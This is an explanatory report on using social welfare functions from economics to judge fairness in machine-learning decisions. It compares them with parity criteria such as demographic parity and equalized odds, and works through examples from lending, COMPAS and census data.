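# Social welfare functions as measures of fairness in machine learning

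## What do parity criteria and social welfare functions each measure?

A social welfare function is a formula from economics that combines numbers for how well off each member of a population is into a single score. A planner can use this score to rank policies. Economists have long used such functions to compare taxes and public programmes, and machine learning researchers now also use them to judge whether an automated decision system treats people fairly. Under a more common approach, a system counts as fair when certain rates are equal across social groups.

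The models in question learn from past records, for instance of borrowers and whether each repaid. For a new applicant, the model predicts a label, "will repay" or "will not", from attributes such as income and employment history, and the lender grants or refuses the loan accordingly. A positive decision is the outcome that the person being judged wants, such as a loan or an interview. A qualified person is one whose true label is the favourable one, for example someone who would in fact repay. Lenders find out only later whether a borrower was qualified, and they usually never find out about the people they refuse.

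### Four parity criteria

A parity criterion is a rule that some rate be equal across groups. Write D = 1 for a positive decision, Q = 1 for a qualified person and G for the group, X or Y. P(D = 1 | G = X) is then the share of group X that receives the positive decision. The parity tolerance ε is the largest gap that the rule allows, so a smaller ε is stricter. Four criteria dominate the field, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) still lists them as the most widely used:

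- Demographic parity: equal shares of each group receive the positive decision. |P(D = 1 | G = X) − P(D = 1 | G = Y)| ≤ ε.
- Equality of opportunity: equal shares of the qualified members of each group receive it. |P(D = 1 | Q = 1, G = X) − P(D = 1 | Q = 1, G = Y)| ≤ ε.
- Equalized odds: the previous condition holds, and so does its counterpart for the unqualified, with Q = 0 in place of Q = 1.
- Predictive parity: among those who receive the positive decision, equal shares are qualified. |P(Q = 1 | D = 1, G = X) − P(Q = 1 | D = 1, G = Y)| ≤ ε.

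Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on one group. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity, though it always satisfies equalized odds.

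When the groups contain different shares of qualified people, the four criteria generally cannot all hold at once. If the groups have equal approval rates for qualified people and equal approval rates for unqualified people, they have different overall approval rates and different proportions of qualified people among those approved.

Let t be the approval rate among the qualified and f the rate among the unqualified, each the same in both groups, and let q be the qualified share of a group. The group's overall approval rate is q·t + (1 − q)·f, so the gap between the groups is (q_X − q_Y)(t − f). Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) conclude in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that this gap vanishes only if the groups have the same qualified share or if t = f, in which case the model does no better than a lottery. They illustrate this with a hypothetical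 bank that screens 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay their mortgages on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. The table gives percentages for experienced workers first and young workers second; the last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Screening rule | Selected, of all | Selected, of those who repay | Selected, of those who do not | Repaying, among the selected |
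|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than a lottery | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 33 / 10 |
| Equalized odds | 43 / 34 | 70 / 70 | 30 / 30 | 54 / 21 |
| Demographic parity and equality of opportunity | 30 / 30 | 70 / 70 | 10 / 26 | 78 / 23 |

The best-known real dispute concerned predictive parity in COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica objected that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a rating that is equally reliable for both must have unequal error rates. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

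The conflict is sharpest when the criteria must hold exactly (ε = 0). *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which a slightly looser tolerance left many models that approximately met criteria that are incompatible when exact. So the theorems limit which criteria a designer can satisfy exactly, but we can infer much less from them about which she can satisfy approximately. They also give no reason to prefer one criterion to another.

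### From decisions to welfare

All four criteria count decisions. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) list this among the criteria's main weaknesses, since the same decision can be worth very different amounts to different people. A welfare analysis includes how much each decision is worth to the person it affects.

A benefit measures numerically what a decision gives a person. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) cites one definition from the literature, in which the benefit equals the decision minus the true label, plus 1. A qualified person the lender refuses then gets 0, anyone it judges correctly gets 1, and an unqualified person it approves gets 2. Utility measures numerically how well off the person is under the decision, and it can allow for diminishing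 returns, meaning that an extra unit matters less to someone who already has a lot.

One outcome Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. Measures of inequality can give the dominated outcome a better score. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), a paper on cutting back the output of electricity producers, compares utilities of (2, 1) with utilities of (1, 1). The first pair dominates, yet the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 1/3 for the first and 0 for the second. Anyone minimizing the index would pick (1, 1), which leaves one party one unit worse off without benefiting the other.

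### The power family

A social welfare function turns everyone's benefits or utilities into one score. Countless formulas could do that, and economists narrow them down with axioms, conditions that a reasonable ranking should meet. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, brought four of them into machine learning:

- Monotonicity: if everyone is better off under one outcome, that outcome scores higher.
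- Symmetry: swapping two people's positions leaves the score unchanged, so only the levels matter and never who holds them.
- Independence of unconcerned people: someone who fares the same under two outcomes has no influence on which of them ranks higher.
- Independence of common scale: multiplying everyone's number by the same positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged.

Given continuity as well (no sudden jumps in the ranking), the first three force the function into a sum, w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ), where xᵢ is person i's benefit or utility and w is the same for all. The scale condition then removes most candidates for w. Take w(x) = ln(1 + x), which looks harmless. It ranks (3, 3) above (1, 6), by 2.77 to 2.64. Restate the same amounts in units ten times as large and it ranks (0.3, 0.3) below (0.1, 0.6), by 0.52 to 0.57. A theorem of Debreu and Gorman establishes which functions survive,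 up to changes that leave the ranking alone:

- for p > 0, the sum of xᵢᵖ;
- for p = 0, the sum of ln xᵢ;
- for p < 0, minus the sum of xᵢᵖ (the minus sign is there because xᵖ falls as x rises).

The exponent p is the only choice left. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, adds two conditions that fix the units and arrives at the power mean: average the xᵢᵖ, then take the p-th root. It ranks outcomes as the sums do, and its value is easier to read, because it is the level which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good. For two people with utilities 4 and 1:

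| Exponent | What the function does | Power mean of (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | adds up utilities | 2.5 |
| p = 1/2 | adds up square roots | 2.25 |
| p = 0 | adds up logarithms (Nash welfare) | 2 |
| p = −1 | penalizes the sum of reciprocals | 1.6 |
| p → −∞ | looks only at the worst off | 1 |

The lower p is, the more inequality reduces welfare. The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle requires welfare to rise when some benefit moves from a better-off to a worse-off person, by less than half the gap between them. For example, turning (4, 1) into (3, 2) raises the sum of square roots from 3 to about 3.15. Every p below 1 satisfies this principle. At p = 1 such transfers leave welfare unchanged, and at p above 1 they lower it. Heidari and colleagues use p between 0 and 1.

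Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, use another common form, a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's welfare weight determines how much a gain to that person counts. Equal weights give the plain sum that they associate with Jeremy Bentham, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the rule associated with John Rawls. In the power family, a person's effective weight depends on p and on their utility. At p = 1/2, a tiny gain to someone at utility 1 counts twice as much as the same gain to someone at utility 4.

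Heidari and colleagues write the exponent p as α. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use the same family under its engineering name, alpha fairness, where α is 1 − p. So α = 1 means the plain sum in the first paper and Nash welfare in the second, and α = 0 means the reverse. From here on, this report uses p for the exponent.

### Two groups of 100

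Suppose groups X and Y each contain 100 loan applicants, and that a loan is good for whoever gets it.

A model that approves 40 people in each group meets demographic parity exactly. A second model approves the same 80 people and 25 more, for a total of 60 in X and 45 in Y. Its gap is 15 percentage points, so it fails demographic parity at any tolerance below 0.15. But the second model Pareto-dominates the first, since both groups do better and no individual loses, and every function in the family with a finite p gives it a higher score. A regulator who insisted on 40 approvals in each group would be levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else.

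Now suppose the lender has exactly 100 loans, and all 200 applicants start from the same position and would gain the same amount from a loan. Splitting the loans 50/50 or 60/40 between the groups produces the same list of utilities in a different order, since 100 people get a loan and 100 don't either way. By symmetry, the two splits get the same welfare score at every p. But the even split satisfies demographic parity with ε = 0.1, while the 60/40 split violates it.

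This tie depends on applying the function to individuals' utilities. Cousins applies it to group averages instead. If a loan is worth 1 and a refusal 0, the averages are (0.5, 0.5) for the even split and (0.6, 0.4) for the uneven one. At p = 1/2 their power means are 0.500 and 0.495, so the even split scores slightly higher. Whether a welfare function registers differences between groups at all can therefore depend on whether it takes individuals or group averages as inputs, a choice separate from p.

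Finally, suppose everyone in X starts with utility 4, everyone in Y starts with utility 1, and a loan adds 1 to either. Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy is to rank people by how much approving each would raise welfare, then approve from the top until the loans run out. At p = 1/2, approving someone raises welfare by √5 − √4 = 0.24 in X and √2 − √1 = 0.41 in Y. All 100 loans therefore go to Y, which is the largest possible departure from demographic parity between two groups.

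The split that maximizes welfare depends on the inputs, so maximizing welfare neither requires equal approval rates in general nor rules them out. At p = 1, an approval adds 1 in either group, so every split gives the same welfare. If a loan is worth 1 to people in Y and more than about 1.83 to people in X, then at p = 1/2 all the loans go to X instead. At p = 0, this happens only if a loan is worth more than 4 to people in X. If both groups start at the same level, and each has 50 people who would gain 2 and 50 who would gain 1, the 100 largest gains are split evenly between X and Y, and maximizing welfare yields equal rates.

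### Parity as equal welfare

Parity criteria imply a view of welfare. In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) define a group's welfare as the average utility its members get from the lender's decisions, with a refusal worth 0. They call a classifier welfare-equalizing if this average is the same in both groups. If every loan is worth 1 to the person who gets it, a group's average utility is its approval rate, so equal welfare is the same as demographic parity.

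Equality of opportunity requires a stranger utility function. A loan is worth nothing to a borrower who will default, and to a good borrower it is worth 1 divided by the share of good borrowers in the group. Suppose group X has 80 good borrowers among its 100 members and group Y has 40 among its 100. A loan to a good borrower is then worth 1.25 in X and 2.5 in Y. Approving 60 of the good borrowers in X and 30 in Y gives each group an average utility of 0.75, which is the share of its good borrowers who got a loan. Ben-Porat and colleagues treat dividing by the share of good borrowers as a routine rescaling that sets each group's highest possible welfare to 1. But if these utilities are read as actual benefits, a loan to a good borrower in Y is worth twice as much as one in X.

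Even in this form, parity measures only the gap between the groups. A lender who refuses everyone gives both groups an average of zero and satisfies the constraint perfectly. A welfare function measures the level of utility, and for p below 1 it also accounts for the spread.

A single error rate is also a poor measure of how well off people are. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of pretrial detention, where the false positive rate is the share of defendants detained among those who would not have reoffended. If the number of defendants who would not reoffend grows while the number of them in detention stays the same, the rate falls even though no detained person is better off.

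The hidden utilities matter in practice because a regulator can get them wrong. In an example by Ben-Porat and colleagues, a bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default. Without regulation, it lends to two thirds of one group and one third of the other. Everyone actually values a loan equally, so the second group is worse off. But the regulator imposes equality of opportunity, which requires the bank to approve good borrowers at the same rate in both groups. The bank was already lending to all of the second group's few good borrowers but only 6/7 of the first group's, so its cheapest way to comply is to lend less to the second group. That group's approval rate drops from 1/3 to 2/7.

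They also prove that this cannot happen if the regulator's assumed utilities and the real ones agree on which group is worse off under the unconstrained bank, even if she misjudges how much people value loans. In that case, the constraint never lowers that group's welfare, and everyone in it who would have received a loan without the constraint still gets one. This is because the bank's revenue from each group peaks at the welfare level it would choose freely and falls on either side, so the most profitable common level lies between the two peaks.

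## How can a model be trained to guarantee a minimum of social welfare?

Heidari and colleagues require a minimum level of welfare when training a model. The learning algorithm searches for the most accurate model among those that give people an average utility of at least τ, the welfare floor. An example with four models and five people shows why they set a minimum for welfare instead of a maximum for inequality. Each model predicts salaries, and a person's benefit is their predicted salary.

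| Model | Benefits of the five people | Mean benefit | Lowest benefit | Average utility at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 each | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.996 |

The last column averages the square roots of the benefits. A and B have the same total benefit, but A scores higher because its benefits are divided evenly. C scores higher than D for the same reason. Any measure of inequality ranks A above D, since everyone under A gets the same benefit. But four of the five people get between 0.1 and 0.5 more under D, and the fifth gets only 0.02 less. Because of that small loss, D does not Pareto-dominate A, so Pareto dominance does not rank the two. Average utility is much higher under D.

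D also scores higher at every other p between 0 and 1. The order reverses only when p falls below about −64, where the function depends almost entirely on the lowest benefit, which is 0.78 for D and 0.80 for the alternative.

### The argument from behind the veil

Why should average utility measure fairness? Heidari and colleagues appeal to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. Applied to a decision system, the argument has four premises:

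1. The fairest model is the one a person would choose if she knew that she would be one of its subjects, but not which one.
2. She has the same chance of turning out to be each of them.
3. She chooses the model that gives her the highest expected utility.
4. She is averse to risk. Her utility from a benefit b is bᵖ, with p between 0 and 1, so she would rather have 1 for certain than an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5.

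With n subjects, her expected utility is (b₁ᵖ + … + bₙᵖ)/n. This is the power family again, divided by the number of people.

The first premise comes from Rawls, and the second and third come from the economist John Harsanyi, who published a version of the thought experiment in 1953, before Rawls. Harsanyi (1975) explains in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that someone who has a 1/n chance of taking each of the n places in society and maximizes expected utility will rank societies by their average utility. Rawls concluded instead that people behind the veil would follow the maximin rule and choose the society whose worst position is best.

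The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists three conditions under which Rawls thought maximin rational: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the minimum she secures is good enough that she cares little about getting more, and the alternatives include outcomes she could not accept. He also stressed that people choose the basic rules of their society only once and cannot renegotiate them.

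Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to absurd choices. Someone with a dull job offer in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to stay in New York, however small the chance of a plane crash on the way to Chicago. In his view, anyone who follows the rule in effect treats the worst outcome as nearly certain. He thought maximin also fails as a principle of justice. Suppose two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the second patient gets the drug because he is worse off.

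Few decision systems meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin. A designer can calculate how many people end up with each level of benefit, and a lender can replace a bad model. Pretrial detention comes closer, since months in jail may be an outcome that nobody could accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls denied that maximin was a suitable general guide to choice under uncertainty. Heidari and colleagues can therefore reject maximin for a lending model without refuting Rawls, but they cannot cite him in support of average utility.

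The equal-chance premise remains in dispute. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two men disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake about rational choice. Weithman, in *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, objects to a recent theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak partly because it gives the people behind the veil the information they would need to assign equal chances. Harsanyi also read the premise as a purely moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. On that reading, it plays the same role as the symmetry axiom, and the veil adds little to the axioms.

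The fourth premise has a different weakness. The argument uses the same number, p, for how much people dislike risk, which is a fact about them that researchers could try to measure, and for how much inequality should count against an outcome, which is a moral choice. It also assumes that p is the same for everyone.

### The floor as a training constraint

Ordinary training minimizes a loss, a number for how far the predictions miss the true labels. In linear regression, the prediction ŷ is a weighted sum of a person's attributes plus a constant, and the loss is the sum of squared errors. Heidari and colleagues use the benefit formula given earlier, ŷ − y + 1 with y as the true label, and solve this problem:

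- minimize Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²
- subject to (1/n) Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1)ᵖ ≥ τ.

A perfectly accurate model gives everyone a benefit of 1, so average utility is 1 at every p. Such a model already meets any minimum of 1 or less, so a minimum in that range only limits the harm that an imperfect model may do. A minimum above 1 forces the model to make errors in people's favour.

The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it exactly. The loss is bowl-shaped, which means a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Any blend of two permitted models is also permitted, provided the benefit is linear in the prediction. Averaging the weights of two linear models then averages each person's predictions and benefits. When p is below 1, the utility of an average benefit is at least as high as the average of the two utilities. For example, if p = 1/2 and a person's benefit is 0.25 under one model and 1 under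 the other, the utilities are 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75. The blend gives this person a benefit of 0.625 and a utility of 0.79. So if both models meet the welfare minimum, the blend does too.

Requiring benefit to be linear in the prediction rules out some plausible benefit functions in regression. It rules out none for yes-or-no decisions, because each true label has only two possible predictions and a straight line passes through any two points.

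A classifier turns a score into a yes-or-no decision by checking whether the score is above or below zero, and this jump makes the training problem non-convex. Heidari and colleagues therefore apply the welfare floor to the score itself, divided by 5 to keep the benefits from going negative. They also fix the length of the weight vector at 1, because otherwise the algorithm could raise the measured benefits by scaling up every weight without changing any decisions. But vectors of length 1 form the surface of a sphere, and the midpoint between two points on that surface lies inside it, so their classification problem is still not convex. Because the floor applies to scores rather than decisions, a designer who wants a guaranteed minimum for actual decisions has to check it after training.

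### Welfare and the Atkinson index

A welfare floor can also limit inequality. The Atkinson index, a standard measure of income inequality, is 1 minus the ratio of the power mean to the ordinary mean. It gives the share of the total benefit that people could lose without any fall in welfare if they divided the rest equally. Cousins rearranges the definition:

power mean = mean benefit × (1 − Atkinson index).

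Heidari and colleagues prove that, for p between 0 and 1, if two models have the same mean benefit, the one with more welfare has the lower index. When the means differ, the two measures can disagree. At p = 1/2, the index is 0 for A and C, 0.008 for D and 0.023 for B. D has a higher index than A but also more welfare, because inequality reduces its welfare by only 0.8% and its mean is 25% higher.

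### What a higher floor did on real data

Heidari and colleagues tested the measure on records of 5,278 defendants from the COMPAS data. The positive decision is a prediction that the defendant will not reoffend. They set a defendant's benefit at 0 if the model wrongly predicts that they will reoffend, 1 if its prediction is correct, and 1.5 if it wrongly predicts that they will not.

They first trained five common types of model without a welfare floor and ranked them at p = 0.8. Welfare and the Atkinson index gave the same order, but the test included no pair like A and D. The agreement was nearly inevitable because the two measures must agree when mean benefits are equal, and the models' means were close, at 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0.89 and 0.89.

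They then trained models with increasingly high minimums for social welfare, on COMPAS and on a second dataset, Crime and Communities. The second dataset covers 1,994 American communities. The model predicts each community's rate of violent crime, on a reversed scale where a higher number means less crime. The two groups are communities with and without a non-white majority. Welfare is therefore measured for whole communities rather than individual people, and a community benefits when its predicted crime rate is lower than its actual rate.

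| As τ rises | COMPAS (yes or no) | Crime and Communities (a number) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | falls | falls |
| Atkinson index | falls | falls |
| Gap between groups in errors against people | falls to 0 | falls to 0 |
| Gap between groups in errors in people's favour | falls to 0 | falls, but never reaches 0 |
| Demographic parity gap (for numbers, the gap in mean predictions) | falls towards 0 | falls, then climbs back |

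A lower p made inequality fall faster but reduced accuracy more. The fall in the COMPAS gaps is less impressive than it looks, because the model labels more defendants safe as the floor rises, and once it labels nearly everyone safe, little gap can remain. Meanwhile, the weight on being male changed from negative to positive, so more men received the favourable label.

In regression, a model can also reach a high floor by adding the same constant to every prediction. Heidari and colleagues prove that this is the best solution when the true labels are an exact linear function of the attributes and τ is above 1. The constant is τ^(1/p) − 1. At p = 1/2 and τ = 1.1, for example, it is 1.1² − 1 = 0.21, which raises everyone's benefit to 1.21 and everyone's utility to 1.1. Equal additions meet the floor with the least loss because squared loss penalizes one large error more than several small ones,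 and because utility has diminishing returns. But they raise each group's average prediction by the same amount, so the gap between the averages doesn't change. A high welfare floor therefore does not secure demographic parity in regression, even where it makes benefits equal.

### Scarce places and people's own choices

Only the pursuit of accuracy limits approvals in this method. Heidari and colleagues show that a designer who maximized their welfare measure alone would give everyone the positive decision, even with a perfect predictor. Suppose half of the COMPAS defendants would reoffend. At p = 0.8, perfect predictions yield an average utility of 1, while labelling everyone safe yields 1.19. The measure covers only the people the system judges, so the method accounts for the victims of later crimes and the lender's losses on bad loans only insofar as the designer's concern for accuracy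 reflects them.

If a lender has only 100 loans to give, the model needs a limit on the number of approvals. With the COMPAS-style benefits, the best policy under this limit is to approve the 100 applicants who are most likely to be qualified, whatever the value of p. This is because approving a qualified applicant raises utility from 0 to 1, while approving an unqualified one raises it from 1 to 1.5ᵖ, a gain of 0.22 at p = 1/2 and never more than 0.5 for p up to 1. A lender who cared only about repayment would choose the same people if all the loans had the same terms.

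In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) criticize fairness research for, among other things, neglecting scarcity. They acknowledge that work on welfare in this field treats positive predictions as limited, but they say it leaves out the wider economics of scarcity. They propose writing the limit, such as a fixed number of jobs or amount of money to lend, directly into the problem and maximizing utility over the feasible allocations.

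They also argue that accuracy is itself a welfare function. If each person has a utility of 1 when the model's prediction about them is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and everyone is weighted equally, then average welfare is the share of correct predictions. Someone who trains for accuracy has therefore already decided how much each person counts. On this view, Heidari and colleagues maximize one welfare function subject to a floor on another. This interpretation suits medical diagnosis, where patients want the right answer, better than lending, where an applicant who would default may still want the model to predict that he will repay.

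Rosenfeld and Xu also complain that fairness researchers say little about what people themselves choose to do. They imagine a school that uses past records to pick students for help with a final exam. Some of the chosen students may not take part, which leaves places empty, and others may learn to look like good candidates. Similarly, equal admission rates can fail to help a minority whose members do not apply. A welfare function that counted each offer as a benefit would include help that nobody received. Their position paper offers no algorithm that solves these problems.

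### Counting benefits or losses

Heidari and colleagues chose the benefit values of 0, 1 and 1.5 rather than measuring what the predictions were worth to defendants. The values depend on whether a person did better or worse than their true label warranted, not on how well off they are. If a lender used the same values, a borrower who gets a loan and repays it would score 1, and so would an applicant whom the lender rightly refuses. A group in which everyone deserves and gets a loan would therefore have the same welfare as a group in which nobody deserves or gets one.

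The "+ 1" in the regression benefit is also arbitrary, and changing it can change the ranking. Suppose one model's predictions for two people miss by −0.8 and +0.2, and another's miss by −0.35 for both. With the constant at 1, the benefits are (0.2, 1.2) and (0.65, 0.65), and at p = 1/2 the even model scores higher, 0.81 to 0.77. With the constant at 10, the uneven model scores higher, 3.113 to 3.106. The common-scale axiom doesn't prevent this, because it covers multiplication and not addition. Cousins shows that as such a constant grows, every function in the power family comes to rank outcomes by the plain average, so the preference for equality disappears.

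His alternative is to aggregate losses directly, since most learning tasks have a loss but no natural measure of positive utility. The result, which he calls malfare, is a measure of overall harm that the designer tries to minimize. It is the power mean of the groups' average losses, with p at least 1. As p grows, the group with the largest loss has more influence on the result. Two equally large groups with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 have a malfare of 0.2 at p = 1 and 0.224 at p = 2. If both groups have a loss of 0.2, malfare is 0.2 at either value of p. Minimizing malfare is equivalent to maximizing welfare, with utility set at a constant minus the loss, only at the two extremes, where malfare is either the plain average or the loss of the worst-off group.

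Malfare is also easier than welfare to estimate from a sample. Suppose everyone in one group has utility 1, while in a second, equally weighted group one person in 100 has utility 1 and the rest have 0. The Nash welfare of the two group averages, as a power mean, is √(1 × 0.01) = 0.1. But a random sample of 100 people from the second group has a 37% chance of containing nobody with utility 1, and the estimate is then 0. An error of 0.01 in one group's average thus causes an error of 0.1 in welfare. The error in malfare cannot exceed the largest error in any group's average loss. The measure used by Heidari and colleagues avoids the problem differently, by averaging the utilities of individuals.

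Cousins tried malfare on census data, training a classifier to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data cover five ethnic and racial groups, and 85% of the people are white. At p = 1 the model did badly on small and traditionally marginalized groups. As p rose towards 32, losses generally rose for white and Asian people and fell for the others, first mainly for Black people (10% of the data) and later sharply for Native Americans (1%). Part of the improvement for the smallest groups came from overfitting. With only about 400 people in such a group, the model fitted the training data much better than new data, and this gap generally grew with p.

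Cousins claims only that malfare suits tasks that already come with a loss, not that it is the better concept. Malfare removes the need for the invented constant, but a standard loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and so counts a wrongful refusal the same as a wrongful approval. A designer who thinks a wrongful refusal does more harm has to weight the losses accordingly, and choosing those weights takes as much judgement as choosing the benefits of 0, 1 and 1.5.

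## Do stricter parity constraints make the groups they cover better off?

Hu and Chen (2020) found that tightening a parity constraint can leave both groups with fewer approvals. Such a constraint limits the gap between groups but sets no minimum for either. Even so, designers usually treat a smaller permitted gap as fairer.

### A classifier with a limit on the gap

Their classifier is a support vector machine. It scores each person by a weighted sum of the person's attributes plus a constant, and approves everyone who scores above zero. The points with a score of zero form the decision boundary, and a person's score is proportional to their distance from it.

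Training aims for a score of at least 1 for every qualified person and at most −1 for every unqualified person. Anyone who misses this target adds the shortfall to the loss. A qualified person with a score of 0.4, for example, adds 0.6, even though the machine approves her. With θ for the coefficients on the attributes and C for the price of a shortfall, the problem is:

- minimize ½(θ₁² + … + θ_d²) + C × (sum of the shortfalls)
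- subject to |(1/n) Σ(zᵢ − z̄) × scoreᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here zᵢ is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and z̄ is its average. In the second line, ε limits the covariance between group membership and score. Zafar and colleagues proposed this as a substitute for limiting the difference in approval rates, which would make the problem non-convex. The covariance equals the gap between the groups' average scores multiplied by both groups' shares of the population, so for two equally large groups it is a quarter of the gap.

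Hu and Chen define a group's welfare as the share of its members that the machine approves. This assumes that approval always helps, though they note that the definition could allow for loans that harm the borrower.

Covariance can shrink while both groups get fewer approvals. Suppose each group has two members, and people with positive scores are approved. One model gives scores of 3 and 1 in group X and 1 and −1 in group Y. The averages are 2 and 0, and the covariance is 0.5. Another model gives 2 and −1 in X and −0.2 and −0.8 in Y. The averages are 0.5 and −0.5, and the covariance is 0.25. Under the second model, approvals fall from two to one in X and from one to none in Y, but the gap in approval rates is still 50 percentage points.

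### Tracking each person as ε changes

To see whose decision changes and when, Hu and Chen use a number μ that the training problem yields for each person. It measures how much the best attainable loss would fall if that person's target were slightly easier to reach. It is 0 for people who score beyond their target and C for people who fall short of it. For people exactly on target it can take any value from 0 to C. The method has four steps:

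1. Train the machine at ε = 0 and sort people into those beyond their target, those on it and those short of it.
2. Raise ε. For people on target, μ then changes along a straight line, at a rate that comes from a set of linear equations. For everyone else it stays fixed.
3. Calculate how far ε can rise before somebody moves from one set to another. Along this stretch the model changes, but nobody's decision does.
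4. At the end of the stretch, called a breakpoint, move that person to the new set, recalculate the rates and continue.

A model can meet a stricter limit without changing any decision. Halving every score, for instance, halves the covariance but moves nobody across the boundary.

The number of breakpoints tends to be close to the number of people, so the method takes about as long as training a single machine of this kind. A designer can therefore plot each group's approvals for every value of ε before choosing one.

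Between breakpoints, tightening the constraint does not change either group's outcomes. The decision-maker's loss still rises, because the training algorithm has fewer models to choose from. At some breakpoints, one person also loses an approval. This person may be qualified and have just dropped below the target, or unqualified and previously approved by mistake. Their group is worse off, the other group is unaffected, and the decision-maker is no better off.

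Hu and Chen conclude that anyone who always prefers the outcome with the smaller ε violates the Pareto principle, which requires a planner to rank one outcome at least as high as another whenever every party finds it at least as good. The parties are the two groups, each represented by its approval rate, and the decision-maker, represented by the training loss. Hu and Chen do not count individuals as parties, so if ten women lose approvals and eight other women gain them, women as a group count as worse off even though those eight are better off.

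Their way of counting decisions is flawed because their algorithm treats everyone who falls short of the target as misclassified, although they note in their appendix that a shortfall need not be an error. The qualified person with a score of 0.4 falls short but still gets her loan. A breakpoint may therefore occur before a decision actually changes, or when no decision changes at all.

The theorem still holds despite this flaw, because it depends only on the ranges of ε over which no decision changes. A decision-maker who insists on a smaller ε within such a range makes a sacrifice that helps neither group. But this also makes the theorem weak. It shows that the stricter constraint isn't always preferable, but not how often tightening hurts anyone.

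### Women and men in the Adult data

The evidence that both groups can end up worse off comes from an experiment on women and men in Adult, a standard dataset of American census records. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and Hu and Chen treat the prediction as if it decided who gets credit.

Above an ε of about 0.175, the constraint had no effect, because the unconstrained model already met it. As the constraint tightened below that, women generally gained approvals and men lost them. But neither trend was steady, and in places a stricter limit left both groups with fewer approvals. Hu and Chen suggest that a practitioner who puts welfare ahead of parity may prefer an ε of about 0.045 to one of about 0.015.

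This result comes from one dataset and one type of classifier, and the published method for computing the curves counts shortfalls as errors. Counting the scores above zero would show how much the actual approvals differ. Hu and Chen argue that the pattern extends beyond the covariance limit, since the same stretches and breakpoints appear under many other convex substitutes for parity. Uneven curves are therefore likely elsewhere, but this doesn't establish that both groups will be worse off.

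Both groups can lose only if the total number of approvals falls. If a lender always makes exactly 100 loans, every loan that group X loses goes to group Y. The result therefore does not apply when the number of approvals is fixed.

### Which welfare weights would justify a classifier's decisions?

Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, had earlier linked fairness and welfare from the other direction. They started from a classifier's decisions and looked for the welfare weights that would lead a planner to make the same decisions. The planner maximizes a weighted sum of utilities while approving the same number of people as the classifier.

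In the later versions of the work, Hu and Chen prove that such weights exist for any classification. They are inversely proportional to what each person would gain from approval:

welfare weight = k / gain in utility,

where k is the same for everyone. Take two loan applicants with the same score, one earning $20,000 and the other $80,000. Suppose that utility is the logarithm of income and that a loan is worth an extra $10,000. The poorer applicant would gain ln(30/20) = 0.41 and the richer one ln(90/80) = 0.12. A lender who is indifferent between them acts as if a unit of utility counted 3.4 times as much when it went to the richer applicant.

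This can expose a hidden value judgement. A lender who learned of the 3.4, for example, might decide she could not defend it. Economists have used a similar method to infer the weights implied by existing tax systems, and have surveyed people about which weights they would endorse.

But the weights can't justify the decisions, because every possible decision is optimal under some set of weights. Suppose a lender with one loan gives it to a man who would gain 1 unit of welfare rather than a woman who would gain 3, purely out of prejudice. If his weight is 0.8 and hers is 0.2, lending to him adds 0.8 to weighted welfare, while lending to her would add only 0.6, so the prejudiced choice is optimal.

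The formula is even more permissive than this example suggests. If every weight is k divided by the gain, each approval adds k, so the planner is indifferent between all ways of approving the same number of people. The 2018 version avoids these ties by also making a person's weight rise with the classifier's score, which builds the classifier's ranking into the weights.

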